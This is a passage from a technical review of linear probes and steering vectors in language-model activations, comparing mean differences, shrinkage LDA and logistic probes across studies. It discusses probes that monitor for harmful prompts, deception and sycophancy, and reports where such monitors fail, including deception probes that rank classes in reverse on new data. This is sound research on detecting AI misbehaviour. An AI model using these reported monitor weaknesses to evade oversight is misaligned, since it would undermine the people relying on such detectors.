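The raw inverse scores 25 to 27 points lower than Ledoit–Wolf and does worse than a random direction. This is probably because HERALD fits its directions and its neural network on the same examples. An unstable inverse separates the training prompts far better than new ones, so the network learns cut-offs that fail on new prompts. A random direction doesn't separate the training prompts misleadingly well.

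These results show a collapse, but they don't show that it happens near N = d. The study's learning curve continues past 10,000 examples. At that size, the earlier formula predicts that the plain discriminant keeps more than three quarters of its separation in 4,096 dimensions, so sampling error in Σ̂ should not cause a 25-point drop with the full training set. Mohammad and Bayazıt also describe d as much larger than the number of training examples, so they may have used a smaller set for this comparison. Rounding errors along nearly constant directions could also have contributed to the drop.

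Simulations locate the peak more precisely. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, generated 1,000 examples with one useful feature, one spurious feature and q noise features. They whitened the data with the sample covariance and fitted a maximum-margin classifier. With balanced classes and q above n (here the total number of examples), this gives the ridge limit described earlier. Their theorem implies that the noise features add a variance to the score proportional to

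1/(q/n − 1).

This factor is 1 when there are twice as many noise features as examples, 10 when there are 10% more, and 100 when there are 1% more. The useful feature in the simulation is very clear, so by the same theorem accuracy would still be about 99.9% with 10% more noise features than examples, and would not fall to 84% until there were only 1% more. An experiment on a well-separated behaviour could therefore miss the peak unless some of its sample sizes are very close to d.

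The second prediction, that most reasonable amounts of shrinkage repair the damage, has good support. The three regularised versions of LDA in HERALD score within 1.4 points of each other on each model with the full training set. They differ more with 100 examples, where the fixed ridge scores 81.7 and Ledoit–Wolf 79.6. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe Ledoit–Wolf as particularly strong in this setting, but the fixed ridge scores higher in their own results.

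The ridge may have done better because it shrinks more. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B, which would make λ = 0.01 roughly equal to τ. In the earlier case with ten leading directions, the Ledoit–Wolf value was only about a third of that with 128 examples. The comparison is too small to show that a fixed ridge is generally better, but it does not support the view that Ledoit–Wolf is the safest choice with little data.

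Qu provides further evidence from text classification. Qu used a ridge term in place of the truncated pseudo-inverse, whose results had changed with the number of processor threads. For a variant that ranks directions by their total variance relative to their within-class variance, this change raised accuracy on average by about 8 percentage points on two datasets with many classes and by about 5 points on two with few.

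### Whitening text embeddings

Qu's main experiments also test when whitening is worthwhile. They use embeddings from three models that Qu did not train further. Each embedding represents a whole text as one vector. MiniLM and BGE-large are bidirectional encoders, in which every token can draw on the tokens before and after it. MiniLM's embeddings have 384 dimensions and BGE-large's have 1,024. E5-Mistral adapts a 7-billion-parameter language model to produce embeddings of 4,096 dimensions.

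The four datasets are AG News, with 4 news topics; TREC, with 6 types of question; Banking77, with 77 kinds of banking query; and CLINC150, with 150 kinds of user request. For each dataset and embedding model, Qu trained classifiers on 2, 3, 5 and 10 examples per class, which gives 48 settings. Each result is the mean accuracy on the dataset's full test set over ten random training samples.

Three of the classifiers correspond to the estimators discussed here. Nearest centroid assigns a text to the class with the closest mean, which for two classes is equivalent to scoring the text along the mean difference. Shrinkage LDA first whitens the embeddings with a Ledoit–Wolf covariance pooled over all classes. The third is a logistic probe whose penalty Qu chose by cross-validation on the few training examples. An earlier version with the software's default penalty was 3 to 4 points less accurate,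 which again shows how much a comparison can depend on the penalty.

On E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA was the most accurate of the three estimators in all 16 settings, beating nearest centroid by an average of 7.1 points and the logistic probe by 3.1. On BGE-large, it was less accurate than nearest centroid in all 16 settings, by an average of about 1.5 points. The counts over all 48 settings imply that it matched or beat nearest centroid in only 4 of the 16 MiniLM settings. Across BGE-large and MiniLM, the two bidirectional encoders, it matched or beat the logistic probe in 10 of 32 settings, 8 of them on TREC.

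Vector size does not explain this contrast. Qu reduced the E5-Mistral embeddings to their first 1,024 principal components. The table shows accuracy on Banking77 with five examples per class.

| Embeddings | d | Nearest centroid | Shrinkage LDA | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 76.8% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 84.6% | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 60.2% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
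| E5-Mistral, reduced | 1,024 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

BGE-large and the reduced E5-Mistral have the same dimension, number of examples and classes, but whitening lowers the score by 2.5 points on one and raises it by 12.1 on the other. This is strong evidence for the fourth prediction, that d/n alone does not determine which estimator is better.

Qu noticed the pattern only after the main comparison, and set the criteria for further tests before running them. In the test with reduced embeddings, shrinkage LDA's gain over nearest centroid was larger on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large in all eight combinations of dataset and sample size.

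The third prediction could explain this if high-variance directions carry variation unrelated to the classes in E5-Mistral but differences between classes in BGE-large. Qu did not measure which directions carry the class differences, so this explanation is untested. It is consistent with one of Qu's measures, in which each direction is divided by its total variance and E5-Mistral's classes appear better separated than those of the other two models.

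E5-Mistral is also the only embedding model of its kind in the study. Its embeddings were trained to place similar texts close together, unlike the internal activations that probes usually read. The results therefore show that whitening can help one language-model representation and slightly hurt another, but we can't tell from them which of the two the activations in a given probing task will resemble.

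Qu also tested a regularised Fisher discriminant, RKFD, with a ridge chosen by cross-validation. It beat the best of seven older variants in 45 of the 48 settings. The best older variant was nearly always the one that uses only the differences between class means, which is also RKFD's limit for a very large ridge. These wins are weaker evidence for whitening than they seem, because both methods classify a text by its single nearest training example. That rule compares two individual texts, each with its own within-class variation, so directions with high within-class variance harm it more than they harm a comparison with a class mean. RKFD matched or beat nearest centroid in only 17 settings.

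The choice of embedding model mattered more than the estimator. With two examples per class on Banking77, E5-Mistral trailed BGE-large by 21.7 points with the logistic probe and by 11.7 points with shrinkage LDA, so whitening removed nearly half of the gap. But shrinkage LDA on E5-Mistral matched or beat the better of BGE-large's two simple baselines, nearest centroid and the logistic probe, in only 4 of 16 settings, all on TREC.

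### Why the gain shrank with more examples

On Banking77, Qu found that RKFD's gain over nearest centroid was larger on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large, by 14.7 points with 10 examples per class, 12.5 with 20, and 11.4 with 30. This decline does not mean that whitening matters less for an ordinary two-class probe as the number of labels grows.

More examples reduce the errors in the class means. These errors harm nearest centroid most along high-variance directions, so it gains more from the added examples than the whitened classifier does, and the gap between the two narrows.

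The covariance estimate, however, is already fairly accurate in this experiment because all 77 classes share it. Ten examples per class give 770 texts and a covariance of rank up to 693, while each mean still depends on only ten texts. A two-class probe with ten examples per class has 20 examples and a covariance of rank at most 18. For such a probe, more examples improve the covariance as well as the means, so the benefit of whitening can grow.

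Case A, which has a single high-variance nuisance direction, illustrates this. The table gives approximate AUROCs from the earlier random-matrix formula, with λ = τ.

| Examples per class | Mean difference | Shrunken LDA, covariance from the two classes | Shrunken LDA, covariance from 77 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

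With ten examples per class, the gain from whitening is 0.05 when the covariance is estimated from the two classes alone and 0.15 when it is pooled over 77 classes. With 64 examples per class, the two-class estimate gives a gain of 0.27.

If δ had no component along the nuisance direction, the mean difference would eventually catch up, and the gain would shrink as in Qu's experiment. The gain should therefore shrink when noise in the means is the main problem and the covariance is already good.

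### Small differences in two larger benchmarks

With the full training set, LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage beats the mean difference in HERALD by 0.5 points on Llama-8B and by 0.8 on the other two models. Mohammad and Bayazıt treat differences of at least 0.5 as statistically significant. The advantage is consistent, but HERALD is a poor test of its size because a random direction already reaches 77.2 on Llama-8B. The detector combines scores from every layer, so it can recover much of the signal even when the individual directions are poor.

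In another control, Mohammad and Bayazıt used the direction along which harmful prompts vary most around their own mean, which ignores the difference between harmful and safe prompts. It scored 85.4 on Llama-8B, only 0.4 below the mean difference. The highest-variance direction may carry information about harm, as in case B, or the pipeline may compensate for a poor choice of direction. We can't tell which from the final F1.

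Comparing only the last layer removes some of this compensation. There, the LDA direction scored 84.7 on Llama-8B and a logistic probe scored 83.1. LDA led on all four models tested, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. This lead does not establish that LDA is better, because the study does not report the logistic probe's penalty, and the penalty alone changed accuracy by 3 points in the earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues. The comparison also did not include the mean difference.

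AxBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, compares the mean difference with a trained probe on many more concepts, 500 in all, taken from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders had found in the Gemma-2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into a large set of features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it. The 72 negative examples are ordinary responses from the Gemma model under study to instructions drawn independently of the concept.

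The test set also contains hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. They make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising vocabulary alone. They also partly control for authorship, since in the training data one model wrote the positives and another wrote the negatives.

Wu and colleagues scored every token and combined the scores into one per passage. The table shows AUROC averaged over the concepts.

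| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The mean difference and the logistic probe do not differ significantly overall. With 500 concepts, a large average advantage for either would have been visible. But a classifier that only counts words scores less than 0.03 lower, so the comparison is a weak test of which direction is better.

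Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative passages per concept, so that about 1% of passages were positive. Averaged over the four model layers, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the mean difference and from 0.91 to 0.69 for the logistic probe. The mean difference scored higher at every layer. When positives are rare, a few high-scoring negatives can lower F1 substantially, so a monitor for rare behaviour should be tested on data where the behaviour occurs at a realistic rate.

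AxBench shows that a trained probe does not always beat the mean difference with 144 labelled texts. It does not test shrinkage LDA, so it does not show whether regularised whitening would have helped.

### A loud nuisance that correlates with the label

Holstege and colleagues examine more directly what happens when a high-variance direction carries a spurious feature. In their simulation, the useful feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spurious feature is five times as large, and its sign agrees with the class in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples.

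For the useful and spurious features, the mean difference is (2, 8), so it gives the spurious feature four times the weight of the useful one. This probe classifies about 90% of the training distribution correctly but only 50% of the test data, because its output depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. The exceptions in the training data give that feature a within-class variance of 9.25, compared with 0.01 for the useful one. The discriminant therefore gives the spurious feature only 0.4% of the useful feature's weight and classifies nearly all test examples correctly.

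The same method helped on real images. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to identify the type of bird, which usually matches the background. Holstege and colleagues took representations from an image network, whitened them with nonlinear shrinkage and fitted a penalised logistic probe. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with standardising each coordinate, so standardising was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing.

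Unlike Qu, they also measured how the probes relate to the covariance. The probe lay mostly along high-variance directions without whitening, and along directions of much lower variance after it. This shift and the higher accuracy support the mechanism behind the third prediction. Whitening also helped on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender.

MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and its spurious feature is the presence of a negation word. Whitening again moved the probe towards lower-variance directions, but its effect on worst-group accuracy was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may need it. When they added whitening to a method that first removes suspect coordinates, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

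These experiments use image models and BERT, an older and much smaller language model. All of the models were trained on the task beforehand. The mechanism depends only on the covariance, so it should also apply to probes for deception or harm if the confound varies within each class.

### Probes on new kinds of data

A probe for deception or high-stakes requests will usually be used on text that differs from its training examples. Whitening helps on such text when a nuisance feature varies as before but loses its correlation with the label, as in Waterbirds. But it hurts when the new text varies along directions that had little variance in the training data, just as whitening with the covariance of general text hurt in the earlier truth example.

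In an early test of transfer, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on one collection of statements, such as comparisons of numbers, and tested them on others, such as translations from Spanish. Mean-difference probes were less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about as accurate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Marks and Tegmark tested the whitened mean difference only on held-out statements from the training collection, so their results do not show how well it transfers.

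Adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements clearly improved transfer, even to statements about other topics. In the two larger models, every type of probe trained on both relations was more than 95% accurate on the translations.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared mean-difference and logistic probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They tested each probe on either the last relevant token or all relevant tokens. For the logistic probe, they also tried attention pooling, which uses learned weights for the tokens.

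| Behaviour and new test data | Best probe | AUROC | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar scenarios | Mean difference, all tokens | 0.992 | All but one of the other probes above 0.95 |
| Deception, role-play | Logistic, all tokens | 0.706 | – |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic, all tokens | 0.774 | Mean difference, all tokens: 0.737 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Mean difference, last token | 0.879 | Last-token and attention logistic probes next |

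Neither estimator is consistently better. The logistic probe's lead of 0.037 on the high-stakes conversations is probably not sampling error, since both probes were tested on the same 2,984 conversations. But the choice of tokens mattered more there, as the last-token probes reached only 0.687 and 0.686. On the two deception sets combined, the logistic probe reached 0.722 with all tokens and 0.571 with only the last token.

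For sycophancy, probes that read the last token worked best. The replies share a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal. The arithmetic test keeps this format, so transferring to it is easier than transferring from invented high-stakes requests to real conversations. On the real conversations, every probe's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower than on held-out examples from the training source.

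Bajwa and Poesio used one fixed penalty for the logistic probes, so tuning it might have changed the ranking. They also used the mean difference to choose the layers, which may have favoured that method slightly. Their summary of earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research suggests that the ranking also depends on which classes the probe separates. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, but the methods performed similarly at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

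The choice of training examples also matters a lot in other studies of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests linear probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B. On one dataset, a probe trained with generic prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, and training with prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Choosing the best type of prompt for each dataset raised the average AUROC by 0.108. That choice used the test results, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

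*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares logistic regression with several other probes, including the mean difference. Among the structured alternatives, a method that uses a two-dimensional truth subspace shows the clearest gain, but it is slight. The logistic probe's AUROC ranges from 0.84 in one test condition to 0.31 in another. A value so far below 0.5 means the probe ranks the classes mostly in reverse, and more training examples of the same kind are unlikely to fix this.

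Comparing separately published probes does not isolate the effect of the estimator. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight linear probes and identifies training data as the biggest difference between them. One was trained on a single pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and another on 129,776 responses.

HERALD also lost accuracy on new data. With Llama-8B, it scored 84.9 on the HarmBench benchmark after training on a collection called Aegis, compared with 97.6 after training on WildGuardMix. This loss of nearly 13 points is larger than the 4 to 8 points that Mohammad and Bayazıt describe as typical. They tested only the Ledoit–Wolf version this way, so the result does not show whether the mean difference would have transferred better.

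Their learning curve also has no matching curve for the mean difference. On WildGuardMix with Llama-8B, F1 rose from 79.6 with 100 examples to 84.1 with 1,000, 85.9 with 10,000 and 86.3 with the full set. Sadeghi and Becker measure AUROC along the whole ridge family, mainly to compare it with steering. None of these studies compares the mean difference, LDA without shrinkage and shrunken LDA on one safety-relevant behaviour as N goes from below d to above it, and then tests all three on new data.

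The table sets the results against the four predictions about probes.

| Prediction | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unshrunk whitening collapses near N = d | The raw inverse costs HERALD 25 to 27 points; in Holstege and colleagues' theorem, noise grows without limit as the number of noise features approaches the number of examples | Collapse confirmed; its location confirmed only in theory and simulation |
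| Most reasonable shrinkage repairs the loss | Three forms of shrinkage in HERALD score within 1.4 points of each other; a ridge raises the accuracy of one of Qu's variants by 5 to 8 points | Supported, though the choice matters more with 100 examples |
| Shrunken whitening helps when loud directions carry nuisance | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises by 13.5 points; shrinkage LDA gains 7.1 points over nearest centroid on E5-Mistral | Supported for images; plausible for E5-Mistral, where the cause is unmeasured |
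| Shrunken whitening hurts when loud directions carry the signal, but only slightly in small samples | Shrinkage LDA loses about 1.5 points to nearest centroid on BGE-large | Consistent with the prediction, but the position of the signal is unmeasured |
| The ratio d/n alone does not decide | With equal d and n, whitening gains 12.1 points on reduced E5-Mistral and loses 2.5 on BGE-large | Well supported, though with only one embedding model built from a generative language model |

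## How the predictions fare in published steering results

The fifth prediction is that more data should not make whitening better than the mean difference for steering unless the mean difference carries a confound, and that any benefit should be greatest in small samples. Steering results are harder to compare than probing results because a large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes. A fair comparison has to weigh the intended change against the damage to the model's output.

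### The mean difference against a trained probe

Kenneth Li and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) made a model's answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. Shifting along the mean difference worked better than shifting along a trained probe's weights. Marks and Tegmark (2023) steered a model as it judged whether statements were true. Mean-difference directions changed its judgements more than logistic-regression directions did, although both kinds of probe had similar accuracy. Im and Li later compared the mean difference with a classifier's direction and a principal component, and also favoured the mean difference.

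The gap is clearest in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues tested the same directions for both detection and steering. The mean difference and the logistic probe detected concepts equally well. To score steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating makes it low. The mean difference averaged about 0.24 and the logistic probe about 0.10. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89.

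These studies compare the mean difference with only one or two alternatives. A logistic probe's direction also depends heavily on its penalty, as the RAPTOR experiments showed. The results therefore don't show whether a lightly whitened direction would steer better than either a trained probe or the mean difference.

### Steering along the whole ridge family

Sadeghi and Becker tested the directions in between on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they estimated directions from true and false answers to 408 questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 1,000 Yelp reviews. They tried every direction w_λ both as a probe on held-out texts and as a steering vector.

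To steer, they added a‖h‖w_λ to the activation h, so the strength a is a fraction of the activation's length. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they had the model continue the phrase "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

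They measured the side effect of steering on 200 unrelated sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. They compared all directions at the same small divergence, so that none would score better merely by disturbing the model more. That divergence was the one the mean difference causes at a strength of 0.1 (0.01 in Gemma).

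| Concept and model | AUROC of the best probe | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference | Gain of the best λ over the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 1% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 10% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 7% |
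| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 31% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 56% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 27% |

The ranges include every λ within one standard error of the best. The last column gives the gain on data not used to choose λ.

For reading, AUROC fell from 0.96–0.98 at the best λ to 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. This is evidence that shrunken whitening can greatly improve a probe when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and it is more direct than the evidence from the previous probing studies. TruthfulQA may suit whitening particularly well because each question has about seven answers, some true and some false, so topic varies within both classes without predicting the label.

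For steering, the best directions lay closer to the mean difference in all six combinations. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, and no intermediate direction was clearly better than the mean difference. Steering Llama along the mean difference multiplied the ratio of the true answer's likelihood to that of the best false answer by about 1.4, compared with 1.07 for the direction at λ = τ. Both effects are small, and a higher ratio may not change which answer the model gives.

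Even λ = 100τ still does some whitening. In 4,096 dimensions, the ridge formula cuts the weight of a direction with 3% of the total variance, relative to a typical direction, by a factor of 63 at λ = τ, 12 at 10τ and about 2 at 100τ. The best steering directions therefore shrink the mean difference's components along the highest-variance directions and leave the proportions among the rest nearly unchanged.

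The pattern did not depend on the exact size of the push. When Sadeghi and Becker allowed between a quarter and four times the original side effect, the best steering direction still lay at 3τ or beyond in every combination, and it was the mean difference only once.

A third concept gave a less clear result. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for questions that the model cannot answer and steered towards "unknown" to make the model abstain. The mean difference raised abstention on uncertain errors (wrong answers that the model rarely repeats when it answers again) by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. The best values of λ for this probe reached 32τ, so it was closer to the mean difference than the truthfulness probes were.

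### Predicting the steering effect from the angle

If only the component of a push along δ̂ changes the behaviour, the effect of pushing along w_λ with strength a is proportional to a·cos(w_λ, δ̂). At a fixed side effect, the effect relative to that of the mean difference is then

S(λ)/S(δ̂) ≈ (a_λ / a_δ̂) · cos(w_λ, δ̂),

where S is the steering effect, and a_λ and a_δ̂ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the permitted side effect. At the probe end of the family, Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines of 0.25 to 0.46. The permitted push there was 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along the mean difference, which is not enough to make up for the angle.

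| Concept and model | λ = τ, predicted and measured | λ = 10τ, predicted and measured | λ = 100τ, predicted and measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.96, 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.79, 0.80 | 1.11, 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33, 0.64 | 0.53, 1.07 | 0.58, 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59, 0.76 | 0.93, 1.21 | 1.12, 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63, 0.79 | 1.03, 1.42 | 1.19, 1.51 |
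| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57, 1.00 | 0.83, 1.27 | 0.86, 1.16 |

The formula gets the shape of the curve right in all six cases, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

Some predictions exceed 1, even though whitening turns the direction away from δ̂. This happens when whitening removes components that disturb unrelated text, which makes a stronger push possible within the side-effect limit. For sentiment in Qwen, the stronger push accounts for 19 of the 51 percentage points gained at 100τ. The other 32 seem to come from components perpendicular to δ̂ that also steer.

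In Gemma the predictions are too low throughout. Its mean difference is a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, but steering along it works about as well as in the other models. Suppose, for example, that δ̂ has a useful component of length 1 and a perpendicular component of length 2 that affects neither the behaviour nor the unrelated text. The useful direction alone has a cosine of 0.45 with δ̂ and reaches the side-effect limit at 0.45 times the strength. The formula therefore predicts that it has 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%, of the mean difference's effect. It actually has 100% of the effect, because both pushes move the activation equally far along the useful direction.

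Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on transferring directions between models supports this explanation. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on unrelated text, then used the maps to transfer Llama's and Qwen's sentiment mean differences to Gemma. The transferred vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as it did. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference therefore seems to contribute little to steering. This extra length does little harm when researchers set the steering strength according to the side effect, but it weakens the vector when they rescale it to a fixed length.

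### Why the gain for sentiment is fragile

The main experiment used different texts to estimate the direction than to steer. The sentiment directions came from the end of the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. If the texts had matched, a gain of 27% to 56% would be a good reason to shrink moderately instead of using the plain mean difference.

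Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matched texts. For sentiment, they estimated each direction from the steering prompts, at the token where steering begins. The gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ had 22% to 54% of the mean difference's steering effect, compared with 76% to 100% in the original experiment.

One possible explanation is that the mean difference from longer reviews contains components irrelevant to the steering prompt, and that moderate whitening removes some of them. Shorter texts could also have contributed, since the best AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.025.

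For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts had the opposite effect, and the best intermediate direction became 87% stronger than the mean difference. This was mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompt. In all six combinations with matched texts, the best λ was still larger for steering than for reading.

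The same ordering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. Rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding it, gave the same ordering in the four cases where the side effect was large enough to compare.

How well a probe performs at a layer poorly predicts how well steering works there. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28.

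Every direction in the study came from fewer examples than dimensions, so the small-λ end of the family is not the true discriminant. For truthfulness, directions at that end had almost no steering effect. This could be because the discriminant is a poor steering direction or because the covariance estimate was poor. Varying the number of examples would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Sadeghi and Becker did not do this.

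### Whitening with plenty of data

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) covers a case with plentiful data. It tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages, so every target language has 2,240 prompts. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers in the target language and a language model's rating of their relevance, also expressed as a percentage.

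The discriminant used 100,000 tokens per language. Tokens from the same text are correlated, so they amount to fewer independent activations. But by the earlier formula, even with only 10,000 independent activations, covariance errors would reduce the separation by only 23%.

| Model and direction | Overall score | Answers in the target language | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean difference | 84.5 | 83.5% | 85.5% |
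| Llama-3.1-8B, LDA | 23.6 | 13.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained probe | 48.6 | 34.0% | 85.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, mean difference | 83.1 | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LDA | 11.1 | 7.0% | 94.3% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, trained probe | 15.0 | 8.6% | 93.8% |

Lack of data cannot explain a deficit of 61 to 72 points. The language is also easy to detect, since trained probes in Llama identified it with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

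The LDA vectors failed mostly by leaving the language of the answers unchanged. In Aya, LDA produced between 3% and 5% of answers in the target language for most languages, close to the 3.1% expected without steering, because one prompt in 32 is already in the target language. Relevance stayed high because the model kept answering sensibly in the original language. LDA worked better in some cases, such as Chinese in Llama, where it scored 87.6, compared with 97.6 for the mean difference.

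The angle between the discriminant and δ explains part of the failure. If δ has equal components along all eigenvectors and the variances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over four orders of magnitude, the exact discriminant has a cosine of 0.47 with δ, and more data cannot raise it. This would roughly halve the effect of a push of fixed length, but most losses in the benchmark are much larger.

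The choice of negative class probably made the problem worse. The negative examples for each target language were a mixture of all the other languages, so differences between those languages count as within-class variance, and whitening suppresses the directions that carry them. Some of these directions probably also distinguish the target language, as in the earlier case where high-variance directions carry the signal.

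The comparison has weaknesses too. It does not hold the side effect constant, and the high relevance of the LDA answers suggests that the model could have tolerated stronger steering. The two methods also used different layers, and the mean difference used 10 million tokens per language, though the extra tokens matter little because 100,000 already determine a mean precisely. LDA steered weakly at nearly every layer and strength tested, so tuning helped little.

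### Covariance as an aid to steering

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* reports an advantage for LDA on mathematical and coding problems. Its method steers selected attention heads when the model is uncertain how to continue a solution. To label each activation, the researchers generated ten continuations from the same point. They labelled the activation positive if all ten reached the correct answer and negative if all ten failed, and discarded it otherwise. They then computed discriminants with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

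In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the discriminant with the mean difference lowered accuracy on all five test sets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH500, 5.0 on AMC23 (two of its 40 problems), and 1.8 and 1.6 on two coding tests. Steering with the mean difference was still more accurate than no steering on every test. An attention head in this model outputs only 128 numbers, so its covariance is much easier to estimate than that of a whole layer.

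But in this method the discriminant sets both the direction of the push and its strength, which increases the further an activation's score falls below the average for correct solutions. With the mean difference, the scores overlap so much that activations leading to correct answers received a push 39% as strong as those leading to wrong ones. The whole gain could therefore come from the discriminant separating the two groups better, rather than from a better direction. Setting the strength with the discriminant and pushing along the mean difference would test this. LEACE, the earlier method for erasing concepts, already combines them this way.

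*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses covariance to remove confounds. The method takes examples of several concepts and subtracts the average of all the concept means from the target concept's mean. It then finds a small subspace in which the target examples lie far from that average and the other examples lie close to it. The steering vector is the projection of the difference in means onto this subspace.

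To test this, the researchers added a confound to the training data for ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% from a single topic. With the skewed set, the unprojected vector's score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector's score fell by only 12%, to 0.543. Using topic labels to delete the topic direction gave a score of 0.583.

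The difference arises from how closely each vector aligned with the topic direction. The unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.849 with that direction, so topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. After projection, the cosine was 0.071. The unprojected vector in this test is also the target's mean minus the average of all concepts, rather than an ordinary difference between two classes.

In the main AxBench comparison on three models, the projected vectors scored 75% to 151% higher than ordinary mean differences. The changed reference mean accounts for part of this gain, and the researchers tuned the new method's extra settings for each concept. Prompting still scored higher than any steering method.

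### How removing a confound differs from whitening

Whitening rescales every direction according to its variance, whether the shift along it comes from the concept or the confound, while projection deletes some directions and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 3 along each of two directions, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 25. The confound, an imbalance in topic, adds a shift of 3 along a third direction, which also has variance 25 and is perpendicular to the first two.

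| Method | Resulting vector | Cosine with the concept, (3, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (3, 3, 3) | 0.82 |
| Full whitening | (3, 0.12, 0.12) | 0.73 |
| Deleting the topic direction | (3, 3, 0) | 1.00 |

Whitening nearly removes the topic, but it also nearly removes half of the concept, so the result is worse than the mean difference. The high-variance direction that belongs to the concept cannot be identified from the variances alone, so projection requires further information, such as topic labels or examples of other concepts.

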